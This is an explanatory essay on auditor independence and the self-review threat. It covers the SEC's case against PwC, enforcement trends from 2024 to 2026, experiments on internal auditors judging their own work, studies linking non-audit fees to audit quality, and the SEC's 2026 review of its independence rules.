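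### Why the approvals did not work

Sprankle, who had an obvious interest in getting the job approved, wrote the description that the independence reviewers relied on. The reviewers took some care, since they caught the 1,000 hours in the draft letter, but they missed the design work on the monitoring software because the letter left it out. They could have learned of it from the opening presentation, the design document or a telephone call to the client, but they were reviewing a contract and did not follow the project itself.

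The second project is harder to excuse, since the reviewers had seen both versions. They seem to have thought that anything labelled "audit" needed no independence review, so they stopped asking questions once the label changed. The audit committee had correctly approved the job as consulting, so it knew about the job despite the relabelling. But it never learned that PwC's own reviewers had objected, or that the fee would now count as an audit fee.

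People at the client knew what PwC was doing. The head of internal audit had asked about independence at the start and put in writing that the monitoring project was an implementation. But PwC had assured him that this was allowed, and his company needed the software. A manager who wants a service is a poor judge of whether the auditor may provide it, which is why the law gives that decision to the audit committee. However, the law does not require anyone to tell the committee what such a manager knows.

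The employee at the keyboard matters because the rules let an auditor recommend a control as long as management makes the decision. If this employee had understood the options and sometimes chosen differently from PwC, the arrangement might have been defensible. But the client lacked the expertise to configure the software, so approving PwC's choices was close to a formality. The international code has the same weakness, since it also leaves the judgment to the firm, which according to IESBA's staff must be satisfied that the client's management makes every decision that properly belongs to it. A better test would be whether anyone at the client could have explained why the settings were right.

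The violations involving other clients are evidence against blaming most of this on a single dishonest employee whom no system of approvals would have stopped. The SEC blamed breakdowns in PwC's quality controls, and it found work mislabelled as auditing on numerous engagements over four years. However, the 14 other cases are weaker evidence of harm than one might assume from the totals. A firm can break Rule 3525 by failing to document a discussion about an acceptable service, and the SEC gave details of only three of these clients.

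In the settlement, PwC addressed the reliance on descriptions by promising to review non-audit work while it was in progress and to improve its procedures for deciding whether a service counts as audit or non-audit. But the SEC did not appoint anyone from outside to test the new procedures. PwC's partner responsible for independence and its head of regulatory risk had to certify that the procedures were properly designed, and the SEC's staff could ask for evidence. PwC was therefore reviewing its own safeguards against self-review, although a regulator read the results.

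### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The PCAOB noticed the monitoring project when two sets of approvals had failed to stop it, so a good deal depends on how actively the regulators look. Forman and Karageorge (2026), in *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving Auditors*, counted the actions that the two US regulators brought against audit firms and their staff:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB actions | 51 | 37 |
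| SEC actions | 7 | 2 |
| PCAOB penalties | $35.7 million | $17.7 million |
| SEC penalties | $16.5 million | $0.2 million |

Both of the SEC's actions in 2025 alleged breaches of its independence rules. The PCAOB alleged ethics or independence violations in 8% of its actions that year, or about three cases. In 2022–2024 the share was 19%, or roughly nine cases a year.

A wider count by Cornerstone Research, which covers accounting as well as auditing cases, also fell. The SEC brought 10 such actions in 2025, down from 31, according to Accounting Today's *SEC and PCAOB enforcement falls sharply*.

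Part of the decline came from disruption. Both agencies changed leaders, the longest government shutdown in US history held up their work, and Congress considered abolishing the PCAOB. The years before 2025 had also been unusually busy. The combined total of 39 actions was slightly above the average for 2018–2021, but the SEC had brought almost 15 a year in that period. The PCAOB brought 31 of its 37 actions before its chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July at the SEC's request.

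These numbers are weak evidence of whether firms were following the rules. The SEC's order against PwC came five years after the projects, so cases about work done in 2025 may not appear until around 2030, if regulators find the violations at all.

Forman and Karageorge also describe a shift in enforcement priorities towards fraud and demonstrable harm to investors. The PCAOB cut its enforcement division's budget by 15% for 2026, and its draft strategic plan, published in July 2026, proposes to concentrate on conduct that harms investors. That focus could exclude many independence cases, since the SEC did not have to show a loss to act against PwC. Christina Ho, a former PCAOB board member, argued in 2026 that the board had wasted resources on minor infractions. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the board in May asking instead for a robust enforcement programme that pays more attention to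 auditor independence.

Enforcement continues. Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update* (2026) reports that in August the SEC set up a unit for accounting fraud and auditor misconduct. In June, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Sripetch v. SEC* that the agency can recover illegal profits without proving that investors lost money, which should help it in independence cases. Forman and Karageorge predicted in February that the SEC would bring somewhat more actions against auditors in 2026, though still fewer than it has historically, and that the PCAOB would bring substantially fewer than before.

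The PCAOB is also disclosing less in its settlements. Since July 2026, its staff generally recommend naming the audit client only if the case concerns deficiencies in how the firm performed the audit and the client's own problems are public or soon will be. If an auditor sold a company a banned service, the company's investors would therefore not usually learn from the settlement that their company was involved. The SEC had already withheld the names of all 15 clients in the PwC case.

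In June, the PCAOB proposed loosening a new quality control standard, QC 1000, then due to take effect on 15 December 2026. The standard would have required firms that audit more than 100 listed companies to give outsiders a role in overseeing their quality controls. The board proposed dropping this requirement because it had proved more difficult and expensive than expected, but asked whether to keep it for firms with more than 500 such clients. Firms would still have to evaluate their own controls every year and report any uncorrected deficiencies to the PCAOB.

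## Experiments on people who review their own work

The rules on self-review assume that people are too lenient with their own work, and the Enron and PwC cases cannot show whether this is true. Andersen helped create the Raptors and then accepted them in its audit, but it also had fees to protect, and nobody knows how an auditor without that history would have judged the same papers. Researchers can make this comparison in an experiment by giving similar groups of auditors the same case and changing only who did the earlier work. Any difference in the groups' judgments then comes from that change or from chance.

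Most subjects have been internal auditors, whom companies often ask to help set up a control and later check it. Barr-Pulliam (2019) writes in *The effect of continuous auditing and role duality* that many internal audit departments are small and specialised, which makes it hard to give the two jobs to different people.

### Why people might go easy on their own work

Suppose an internal auditor designs the controls over a company's sales but forgets to include a check of new orders against customers' credit limits. A year later, the same auditor reviews those controls and approves them.

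Memory could explain this. The auditor may remember intending to include the credit check, or may know the rest of the system so well that the gap does not stand out. Unconscious bias could also explain it, if the auditor wants the design to be good and so, without noticing, finds the evidence in its favour more convincing. Psychologists also describe an "escalation of commitment", in which people stick to a decision as the results get worse because changing course would be inconsistent with what they did before. An auditor who sees unpaid bills piling up might blame the economy rather than the missing check. Or the auditor may see the gap but say nothing, because admitting it would damage his or her reputation.

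Memory and unconscious bias are reasons for not seeing an error, and reputation is a reason for not reporting it. Escalation can involve either.

Auditors' own answers are weak evidence of whether they are biased, because they can't report a bias they are unaware of. Barr-Pulliam cites a 2009 survey in which internal auditors in the UK, Ireland and Italy liked doing consulting work but gave mixed answers on whether it made them more or less objective.

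### Reviewing one's own design

The earliest of these experiments is by Plumlee (1985), in *The Standard of Objectivity for Internal Auditors*. Practising internal auditors first designed a control system for an imaginary company, covering either its revenue or its purchasing. Each of them then reviewed a system. Some got their own design back, some got another person's design for the same part of the business, and the rest got another person's design for the other part. Barr-Pulliam reports that the auditors who reviewed their own designs rated the controls as stronger, and malfunctions as less severe, than auditors who had played no part in the design. (Barr-Pulliam gives the direction of this difference but not its size.)

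All the subjects had designed something, so practice at designing controls cannot explain the result. Some reviewed their own revenue system and others reviewed someone else's, so the authorship differed while the subject matter stayed the same. The third group helps show whether having just worked on the same problem affects how people judge another person's solution.

The company was imaginary, so nobody stood to lose a client or face a lawsuit. This suggests that people can be lenient with their own work even when no fee is at stake, a question the SEC's 2003 argument about bookkeeping left open. Plumlee's subtitle is "Memory and Bias Effects", but the ratings alone cannot show which of the two made the reviewers lenient. A researcher would also need to test what the reviewers remembered, and check whether those who remembered their designs best were also the most lenient.

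Doing the work oneself can also usefully improve memory. *Auditors' memory of internal control information* describes an experiment with audit seniors, the mid-level staff of accounting firms. Some filled in a questionnaire about a company's controls, while others reviewed one completed by someone else. Those who filled it in remembered more of both the controls' strengths and their weaknesses. But they had not designed the controls, so they had no reason to overlook the weaknesses. If better memory does not by itself hide faults, Plumlee's result may be due more to authorship than to familiarity.

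Another, more innocent explanation is that people design systems according to their own idea of a good one, so they will probably approve of the result when they see it again, even if they have no wish to defend it. An auditor who thinks credit checks are a waste of time will leave them out of the design and will not object to their absence in the review. That auditor is a poor choice of reviewer even without any bias in favour of his or her own work. The same could be true of a colleague with the same training, which would be a problem for accounting firms that rely on a separate team for the review.

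Church and Schneider (1992), in *Internal Auditor Involvement In Internal Control System Design*, asked whether designing a system affects how people later audit it. According to Barr-Pulliam's summary, they found no significant effect. This need not contradict Plumlee, because an auditor can think highly of a system and still run the usual tests on it, especially if a standard checklist sets them out. If that explains the result, a fixed list of tests would offer some protection, but not for questions that depend on judgment, such as whether a valuation is reasonable.

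### Sticking to an earlier decision

Brody and Kaplan's *Escalation of Commitment Among Internal Auditors* (1996) used a budgeting task with an initial and a final decision. Some auditors made both decisions. Between the two, new information suggested that the initial budget needed to change. According to Barr-Pulliam, auditors who had made the initial decision upheld it anyway.

This result is easier to interpret than Plumlee's in one respect, because the evidence in the budgeting task pointed towards a revision. In Plumlee's experiment, two groups rated a control system differently and either could have been wrong. The people reviewing a stranger's work may have been too harsh. Poor memory is also an unlikely explanation for the budgeting result, because the auditors had the new information in front of them. However, the design cannot separate a sincere belief in the first budget from a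 reluctance to look inconsistent, and setting a budget is a management decision rather than a review.

The task resembles the second version of the customer contracts case, in which a firm that sells only audits finds that a valuation it had accepted for three years was wrong. Brody and Kaplan's result therefore supports rotating audit partners as well as restricting what else an audit firm may sell.

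Giving later decisions to a different person is a standard remedy for escalation. Most of the evidence for it came from students in controlled settings, so *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions* (1989) tested it in a working organisation. The researchers found "conditional support" for separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones, but no support for another proposed remedy, reducing the risk that a project would fail. This modestly supports the international code's safeguard for smaller clients, a reviewer who took no part in the service. But someone who takes over a business project may be free to abandon it, whereas a second reviewer at an audit firm who finds a mistake still has to tell the client that the firm made it.

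### Reporting a failure

The clearest evidence on reporting comes from an Australian experiment that de Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam described in *Internal Audit Involvement in Enterprise Risk Management* (2011). They sent a story to 300 people with the profession's main qualification, Certified Internal Auditor, and 117 replied. In the story, Tim is the chief internal auditor of a listed construction company. One of his staff discovers a serious breakdown in the company's risk management procedures. Company policy requires Tim to report it to the audit committee, but he could quietly fix the procedures instead.

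In one version, Tim had only evaluated the company's risk procedures, and managers had made the final choice. In the other, he had told the risk officer which types of procedure to adopt and had insisted on several cheaper ones. The subjects rated how likely Tim was to report the breakdown, from 1 for highly unlikely to 9 for highly likely. The average was 7.19 when he had been little involved and 5.17 when he had been heavily involved. This gap is about as large as the typical spread of answers within each group. (At one point the article's text attaches these averages to the wrong groups, but its table and conclusion agree.)

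Tim already knows about the breakdown, so the experiment separates unwillingness to report an error from failure to see it. Concern for reputation is the obvious explanation, because in the story the breakdown could affect the performance reviews of those involved. Tim may instead have wanted to protect a friend, since he worked more closely with the risk officer in the second version. He had also taken on duties that the Institute of Internal Auditors tells its members to refuse. The subjects, who all belonged to the institute's Australian branch, may have concluded that a man who ignored this advice would ignore company policy too.

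The subjects predicted what Tim would do rather than what they would do themselves. De Zwaan and colleagues chose this wording because people tend to answer sensitive questions more honestly when asked about someone else. The result therefore shows what experienced auditors expect of one another, which is closer to independence in appearance than to independence in fact. De Zwaan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether involvement actually impairs objectivity.

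Tim's position is plausible. De Zwaan and colleagues cite a 2005 survey of mostly North American respondents, in which internal audit was mainly responsible for risk management in 36% of organisations.

De Zwaan and colleagues also varied the audit committee. The stronger committee consisted entirely of independent members, met at least six times a year and saw Tim in private. The weaker one met twice a year, had never met him privately and left much of the follow-up to others. The committee's strength made no significant difference. When Tim had been heavily involved, the average rating was 5.32 with the stronger committee and 5.06 with the weaker one. The subjects also doubted that either committee would find the breakdown on its own. The same problem arose in the PwC case, where the committee could not question work that nobody had described to it. De Zwaan and colleagues considered whether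 a strict committee might also frighten Tim into silence, which would cancel out the benefit of a closer relationship. They thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, because they had changed the committee's quality and its closeness to Tim together.

An audit committee may protect auditors better against pressure from managers than against embarrassment at their own mistakes. In *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground and reporting lines*, Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018) tested 79 internal auditors. When internal audit was a step towards a job in management, the auditors' risk ratings followed management's wishes if they reported to management, but not if they reported to the audit committee.

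### Separating consulting from auditing

Barr-Pulliam's own experiment tested whether it helps to separate the two kinds of work within a department. In it, 188 internal auditors with an average of 12 years' experience read about a vice president who will miss an annual bonus unless the division's profit rises. In some versions, the vice president can raise profit by reducing the allowance for customers who will not pay. This is accruals-based manipulation, which changes an accounting estimate but not the cash the company spends or receives. In others, the vice president can cut advertising, which is "real" manipulation because the company spends less.

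One sentence told the subjects whether their department's auditing and consulting functions were separate or combined. The story also varied whether the department audited divisions continuously, using software, or once every three years. The subjects then said whether they would report the manipulation if they found it. The shares who said yes were:

| Manipulation | Frequency of audits | Separate functions | Combined functions |
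|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller bad-debt allowance | Continuous | 52% | 44% |
| Smaller bad-debt allowance | Every three years | 50% | 40% |
| Less advertising | Continuous | 96% | 91% |
| Less advertising | Every three years | 86% | 59% |

Overall, about 70% would report the manipulation if the functions were separate, compared with 57% if they were combined. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). About half of it comes from the last row, where six more people would report the manipulation in the group with separate functions than in the group with combined functions, out of 22 in each.

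Separation had a statistically significant effect for advertising but not for bad debts. The bad-debt figures also favour separation, by eight to ten percentage points, but the groups of about 25 people were too small to distinguish that difference from chance. The results therefore do not show that separation works only for advertising. The bad-debt result matters more for outside auditors because testing estimates is a central part of their job, whereas a company can cut its advertising and still record the spending correctly.

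The experiment also only loosely resembles self-review. Nothing in the story suggested that the subjects, or anyone in their department, had designed the division's accounts or controls. The subjects had no earlier work to remember or defend, so the experiment cannot test memory or escalation of commitment. They may have taken the combined functions as a sign that the department had low standards, and answered accordingly.

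In the bad-debt versions, subjects who identified more strongly with the imaginary company were less willing to report the manipulation, and those with a professional certification were more willing. Such loyalty could make an auditor go easy on a colleague's work, although the experiment did not test this. The subjects surveyed by de Zwaan and colleagues were all certified, so they may have been unusually scrupulous.

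A researcher would need more than 400 subjects to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap like the one between Barr-Pulliam's figures of 57% and 70%, according to the standard formula for comparing two percentages. Barr-Pulliam had fewer than half that many, and de Zwaan and colleagues had fewer still. Unless Church and Schneider's experiment was much larger than these, their failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none.

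### Outside firms and separate teams

The laws on auditor independence deal with outside firms, where different employees often did the earlier work. Internal and outside auditors also face different consequences for reporting a mistake. An internal auditor may get a worse performance review, while an outside auditor may lose the firm a client or expose it to a lawsuit. An imaginary case has none of these consequences. Real ones might make auditors check more carefully or keep quiet about what they find.

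Brody, Haynes and White (2014), in *The impact of audit reforms on objectivity*, suggest that internal and external auditors may behave differently. They asked auditors from each group to act as consultants in the sale of a company and judge whether its inventory was obsolete. A lower inventory value would help a buyer bargain for a lower price, while a seller would want a higher value. The internal auditors thought obsolescence more likely when they worked for the buyer than when they worked for the seller. The external auditors' judgments did not depend on which side they advised.

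This experiment tested the advocacy threat rather than the self-review threat, because no participant had an earlier judgment of their own to defend. An external auditor might be fair to both sides in a sale and still be slow to notice a mistake in their own valuation. The result also doesn't prove that the reforms after Enron worked, because external auditors may have been just as objective before them.

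*The Effects of Internal Audit Outsourcing on Perceived External Auditor Independence* comes closer to the situation that the law covers, because it concerns accounting firms that do both a client's internal audit and its outside audit, as Andersen did for Enron. The researchers examined how people who use financial statements see such a firm and whether they approve loans. Their results supported requiring the firm to use separate staff for the two jobs. But this is evidence about how independent the firm appears, and a bank may feel reassured by a separate team even if that team is no more critical of its colleagues' work than those colleagues would be.

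None of these experiments measures how strictly outside auditors judge work by another team at their own firm. A direct test would give such auditors the same doubtful valuation, such as the $120 million figure for the customer contracts. Researchers would tell some that their own firm's specialists had produced it and others that an unrelated firm had. They would record separately whether each auditor doubted the figure and whether he or she would challenge it in front of the client. They could repeat the test with and without a valuation fee at stake to see how much of any leniency came from money and how much from trust in colleagues.

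Without such a test, the experiments support a narrower rule than the one in the law. The results from Plumlee and from Brody and Kaplan are good reasons to stop people from reviewing what they personally designed or decided, and the international code's separate-team safeguard already does that. The case for barring the whole firm depends more on money, which these experiments mostly left out.

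## Whether the bans made audits better, and what they cost

Data on real companies reflect actual fees and lawsuits, but the companies chose which services to buy from their auditors. Researchers therefore have to work out whether a difference in audit quality comes from the auditor's other work or from the kind of company that buys it. The best-known studies use data from before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, when US auditors could still sell the services it banned.

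### Lost objectivity and knowledge spillover

Supporters of the bans expect an auditor that sells other services to be more lenient with the client. Opponents expect a better audit, because the firm's other work teaches it things that help it find errors, a gain economists call knowledge spillover. *Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Prawitt, Sharp and Wood, 2012) contrasts this with "economic bonding", in which the auditor won't challenge aggressive accounting for fear of losing a lucrative client. Economic bonding is the same as the self-interest threat. It doesn't cover an auditor who sincerely sees nothing wrong with a colleague's valuation, although company data can't distinguish that auditor from one who sees a problem and keeps quiet.

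Both predictions could be right at once, because an auditor has to find an error and then insist on correcting it. Suppose a firm that sells only audits finds 60% of a client's material errors and insists on correcting 90% of those, so 54% are corrected. A firm that also does its client's internal audit might know the company better and find 75%, but insist on correcting only 72% of those, which also makes 54%. A researcher comparing the two clients' accounts would see no difference, even though the extra work had changed both how many errors the auditor found and how often it insisted on correcting them. If the second firm insisted on correcting 80% of the errors it found, 60% would be corrected, and a ban would make the accounts worse.

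A lawsuit over SCANA, a South Carolina electricity company, shows why an auditor's knowledge from other work may not help. Laura Posner, a lawyer for the investors, described the case in Accounting Today's *SEC Plans Changes on Audit and Accounting Requirements* (2026). Deloitte had audited SCANA for about 70 years and, she said, had also audited or advised other organisations involved in the same large project. The investors alleged that Deloitte had learned things relevant to the SCANA audit from that work. The case ended in a preliminary settlement, so no court has decided whether this was true. If it was, Deloitte had gained relevant knowledge from its other work and the investors still lost money.

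### Measuring the quality of an audit

A good audit and a bad one usually end in the same standard opinion, so researchers look for signs of quality elsewhere.

A restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, is fairly clear evidence that the auditor approved wrong figures. But restatements cover only the errors that somebody found. If self-review keeps an audit firm from noticing its own mistakes, its clients may restate less often than other companies. The manufacturer in the furnace case would not restate its accounts until someone noticed the $200,000 repair in the equipment total.

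Fraud cases and lawsuits have the same problem, and they also depend on whether regulators and lawyers choose to bring them. Regulators have limited staff, and lawyers tend to sue when shareholders have lost enough to make a case worthwhile. Serious frauds are also rare, so even a large sample of companies contains few of them.

Many researchers therefore look at accruals, the part of a company's profit that it has not yet received in cash. A company with $1 billion of assets might have accruals of $30 million, or 3% of its assets. Researchers estimate a normal level from factors such as the company's size and sales growth. If that level is 1%, the other 2%, or $20 million, is "discretionary", meaning that managers may have created it through their choice of estimates. Researchers can calculate accruals for almost every company, including those never caught doing something wrong. But an unusual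 accrual may be honest, and the estimate of the normal level may be poor.

Some researchers instead check how often auditors warn that a struggling client may not survive. This measures what the auditor did, not just how the accounts turned out, but it provides no information about financially healthy clients.

### The dispute over fees and accruals

The first large test used the fees that companies had to publish from February 2001. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, found that companies paying their auditors more for non-audit work had larger discretionary accruals. They were also more likely to report small earnings surprises, such as a profit just above what analysts had forecast, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the figures to reach a target. Companies paying higher audit fees had smaller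 discretionary accruals and were less likely to report such surprises. The sample contained 3,074 non-financial companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*.

The published fees also showed that auditors were selling their audit clients far more non-audit work than the SEC's figures had suggested in 2000, though part of the gap probably came from the disclosure rule's broad definition of non-audit work.

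A year later, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do nonaudit services compromise auditor independence?*, challenged the result. When they adjusted accruals for each company's financial performance, the result no longer held. They also found no statistically significant link between auditors' fees and whether companies met analysts' forecasts.

Suppose the company with accruals of 3% is growing fast, and equally profitable companies average 2.5%. With the adjustment, only 0.5% of its assets, or $5 million, looks unusual, instead of $20 million. A fast-growing company may also need more consultants, so without the adjustment a researcher could mistake the effect of growth for the effect of a lenient auditor. The adjustment seems right in principle, but if managers have inflated the profit, it can hide some of the manipulation by comparing the company with others that report equally high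 profits.

Even if Frankel and colleagues were right, their result would be weak evidence about self-review, because they looked at total non-audit fees. A company that pays its auditor $2 million to redesign a warehouse looks the same in their data as one that pays $2 million for a system that produces its accounts.

Distraction, rather than a loss of objectivity, could also explain the result. Erik Beardsley of the University of Notre Dame and his colleagues studied what happened when companies pressed their auditors to charge less. *When fee-pressured audit offices focus on non-audit services, financial statements suffer* (Roddel, 2018) reports that audit offices turned their attention to more profitable work such as consulting, which could make their audits worse. If distraction is the problem, banning particular services may not solve it, because an office can be just as busy with a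 permitted service. By 2015 the largest US firms earned more from consulting than from audits and other assurance work. But researchers found no statistically significant link between a firm's consulting revenue and the quality of its audits after the Act.

### Systems work, internal audit and tax

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, avoided the problem of total fees by examining the fees for each type of service separately. They obtained detailed fee data for 1995 to 2000, before companies had to publish these fees, and compared companies that later corrected their accounts with similar companies that did not. *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity*, a trade press article, gives the sample as 382 restating companies and 443 others.

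| Service bought from the auditor | Link with restatements | Treatment under the 2002 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and installing financial systems | None that was statistically significant | Banned |
| Internal audit | None that was statistically significant | Banned |
| Tax | Higher fees went with fewer restatements | Allowed with approval |
| Unspecified other services | Higher fees went with more restatements | Depends on the service |

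Systems design and internal audit are textbook cases of self-review, yet Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz found no clear sign that either had led to restatements. Palmrose had criticised the SEC's proposals at the time, but that is no reason to dismiss the figures. A more serious problem is that restatements can't reveal errors that the auditor's own involvement helped to hide. The lack of a statistically significant link also doesn't prove that there was none, particularly for services that many companies never bought from their auditors.

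The "unspecified" services could have included anything from staff training to the kind of advice Andersen gave Enron on the Raptors, so Congress could hardly have based a ban on this result.

The tax result is the best evidence in the study for knowledge spillover. A firm that prepares a company's tax returns has to examine its transactions in detail, which could help the audit team. But careful companies may prefer to have one firm do both jobs, which could also explain the result. Kinney said the data "doesn't prove a lack of conflict", only that higher tax fees went with fewer restatements in this sample. The significant results came mainly from the larger companies.

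Prawitt and colleagues tested internal audit more directly. They asked whether companies that had given internal audit work to their outside auditor before the Act had higher "accounting risk", which they define as the risk that a company's financial statements contain misleading or fraudulent numbers. The risk was lower at these companies than at those that kept internal audit entirely in-house. It was also lower than at companies that hired a different outside firm, which counts against the idea that any outside professional would have done as well.

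An early version of the study covered 166 listed companies between 2000 and 2002. It used commercial ratings of how likely each company was to face trouble such as a restatement or a class-action lawsuit. These ratings are forecasts, so the study is evidence about apparent risk rather than confirmed errors. Richard Chambers, then president of the Institute of Internal Auditors, objected that the researchers had not measured internal auditors' work on operations, strategy and legal compliance, which a firm could neglect while improving the accounts.

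### Who chose to hire the auditor

These companies were not randomly assigned to an arrangement. Well-run companies may have been more likely to trust their auditor with internal audit, or audit firms may have taken on the extra work only for clients they considered safe. Either would make companies that used their auditor for internal audit look less risky, even if the extra work did not improve the audit.

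Abbott, Parker and colleagues (2007), in *Corporate governance, audit quality, and the Sarbanes-Oxley act*, found that companies with independent, active and expert audit committees were less likely to give routine internal audit work to their outside auditor. If good committees avoided the arrangement, the companies that used it should have had somewhat worse accounts for that reason alone. But Prawitt and colleagues found lower risk at those companies, so weaker oversight can't explain their result. The committees may still have been right about the threat, and they may also have been concerned about how the arrangement would look to investors.

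The years after the ban are not much easier to interpret. Posner pointed out in 2026 that companies restate their accounts less often than before the Act, and that the corrections are typically much smaller. But the Act also created the PCAOB, made executives certify the accounts and required companies to test their controls, and these changes could also explain the improvement. A fairer method compares the change at companies that a ban affected with the change at companies it did not. Suppose the share of companies restating their accounts fell from 8% to 5% after the ban among those whose auditor had also done their internal audit, and from 9% to 6% among all other companies over the same years. In that case, the ban probably had no effect, and something else improved the accounts of both groups.

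The EU introduced its bans together with the fee cap and compulsory changes of audit firm, so any later improvement in audits could come from any of the three. Comparing member states that exempt immaterial valuations with those that don't would be a more precise test, but governments chose whether to allow the exemption, so the two groups may differ in other ways. Germany, for example, withdrew its exemption after the Wirecard scandal, when German audit firms had good reason to be more careful anyway.

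### What investors see

*Are Auditors Compromised by Nonaudit Services?* (Francis, 2006) reviewed about 40 years of research and found no "smoking gun" linking non-audit services to failed audits. One study it discussed found that Australian companies in the 1990s that bought more of these services from their auditors were no slower to recognise bad news in their profits, although Francis warned that the result might not carry over to the United States.

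Francis still thought the services could do harm by making auditors look less independent. He cited evidence that companies paying their auditors large fees for non-audit work had significantly lower share prices. Frankel and colleagues had also found that share prices tended to be slightly lower on the day a company revealed high non-audit fees. MIT Sloan Management Review reported that the researchers called this "modest evidence" that investors wanted compensation for the risk of a worse audit. Ashbaugh and colleagues got different results when they repeated the share-price test.

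Share prices matter to this argument because the rules protect the appearance of independence as well as the fact. If investors pay less for shares in a company whose auditor looks compromised, the company's owners lose money even when every figure is correct. Some economists have argued against the bans on the ground that the disclosure rule of 2000 had already achieved whatever regulation could, because once companies had to publish the fees, any board that found the discount too high could hire a different consultant. This argument works only if investors can tell which fees are dangerous. Companies still publish broad categories, so an investor can't distinguish a job that creates a self-review threat from a harmless one at the same price.

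This evidence gives little support to the idea that the bans on systems work and internal audit reduce errors that somebody later discovers. It is harder to say whether they reduce undiscovered errors, which are the kind that self-review should produce. The studies therefore don't refute the SEC's preventive argument, mostly because they could not test it.

### Duplicated work and too few auditors

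The bans' effect on costs is more certain. A company that may not buy a valuation from its auditor has to pay a second firm to learn about its business, and the auditor then has to check the valuation. If Prawitt and colleagues are right about spillover, the company also gets a slightly worse audit. Survey evidence from shortly after the Act suggested that the total ban on internal audit work could leave some companies with less audit coverage for their money.

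A company can recover part of the loss by letting its internal and outside auditors share more of what they know. For example, if a separate internal audit team discovers in March that a clerk can record sales without proof of delivery, it can tell the outside auditor. The researchers hoped their results would encourage such conversations, and did not call for Congress to repeal the ban.

Companies have also given up services that the law allows. Regulators' concern about independence probably led many to cut the tax work they bought from their auditors to look more independent, according to a study reported by CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication. The evidence on whether such work harms audits is mixed. If Kinney and colleagues' result reflects a real benefit, some of these companies got worse audits as a result of the cuts.

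The largest companies also have trouble finding an eligible auditor. Only the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) can readily audit a large multinational, and such a company usually buys other work from them too. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated from a 2008 survey that 96% of large companies used at least one of the four for non-audit services, compared with 66% of midsize companies and 13% of small ones.

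Firm A audits a hypothetical multinational. Firm B runs the company's internal audit, firm C is installing its accounting system, and firm D values the businesses it buys. If the company wants a new auditor for its 2028 accounts, the firm it chooses must stop any banned work by the end of 2027. Firm C could remain ineligible for longer if the new system starts producing the accounts only after the change of auditor. In the EU, firm C would have had to stop designing the system by the end of 2026, and the company might have to replace firm A.

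The company could prevent this by keeping one of the four free of banned work, but then it would lose that firm's expertise. It could also buy more from smaller consultancies. GAO's figures don't show how many companies had run out of auditors, because the survey question covered permitted services such as tax advice as well as banned ones. The independence rules also aren't the only cause of the limited choice, since Andersen's collapse reduced the number of large firms from five to four.

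### The SEC's review in 2026

Kurt Hohl gives limited choice as one reason for reviewing the rules. Hohl became the SEC's chief accountant in July 2025 after 26 years at EY, according to Starling Insights' *US SEC Weighs Audit Oversight Changes* (2026). In June 2026 he told a conference that a company's chairman and a member of its audit committee had just complained to him that the restrictions left them without a choice. They argued that auditor choice "is an investor protection issue", Ho reports. Investors gain if a company can dismiss a poor auditor, but they gain less if the replacement has to check valuations it produced itself.

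Hohl's other reasons have less to do with self-review. In December 2025 he said that AI had put auditor independence under increasing pressure (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *SEC's Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*). He told the Wall Street Journal that month that the rules were "fairly clear" about direct business relationships with audit clients but harder to apply to indirect ones. Suppose an audit firm and a software company that it does not audit jointly sell an AI product that runs on the computers of a company the firm does audit. The firm then has a commercial interest in its audit client's services without having signed a contract with that client. Hohl said in an interview with KPMG that audit committees have begun to ask what their auditors' use of AI means for independence.

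The first step, new answers to common questions, would draw on six years of private consultations. Companies and audit firms bring difficult cases to the SEC's staff because a wrong answer can be expensive for both. Publishing the staff's replies would let other firms learn from them without changing the rules, but it could still affect what firms do. The staff refused in guidance of this kind to let auditors keep the books of a small subsidiary, so a different answer could allow work that firms now turn down.

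The PCAOB's own rules are the most immediate point of dispute. The board temporarily adopted the accounting profession's independence rules when it began work over 20 years ago, and Hohl says some of them now conflict with newer SEC rules. He argues that without the board's rules, firms would follow the SEC's. The Dig's *Auditor independence*, a critical newsletter by a journalist who once worked on independence compliance at PwC, quotes these remarks.

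Removing a duplicate rule would make no difference to auditors, but not every PCAOB rule is a duplicate. In 2005 the board barred firms from basing their fees for tax services to public audit clients on the result, for example by taking a share of the tax saved. The board also wrote Rule 3525, which PwC broke when it gave an audit committee only the title of a software project. Hohl's complaint about conflicts seems to concern the rules the board inherited from the profession. His remark that the board needs no rules of its own could also apply to the rules it wrote itself, and removing those would take away some of the protections most relevant to self-review.

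Hohl says he wants a framework that is "clear, coherent, and effective in the modern marketplace", not a weaker one.

The Dig does not believe him. He said in December that nothing was "in the works" to loosen the rules, but in May the SEC announced that it would consider revising them. The newsletter also objects that the SEC's chief accountant, the chair of the PCAOB and the head of the body that writes US accounting standards are all former EY partners. The largest firms use software from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in their audits, and have alliances with the same companies to sell it to other clients. The Dig argues that regulators loosen the rules whenever the firms find a new source of income, and that the new technology is just the latest excuse.

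The three officials' common background is a fair reason for suspicion, but it can't show whether a particular rule is worth keeping. Posner's objection is more about the rules themselves. She wants them strengthened because the Big Four's consulting businesses have grown and because the rules do too little to address work for other organisations whose affairs affect the audit client, as she alleged in the SCANA case. She also has an interest of her own, since she sues audit firms for a living. Many of the dozens of letters to the PCAOB about its priorities put AI and private equity's investments in accounting firms at the top, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

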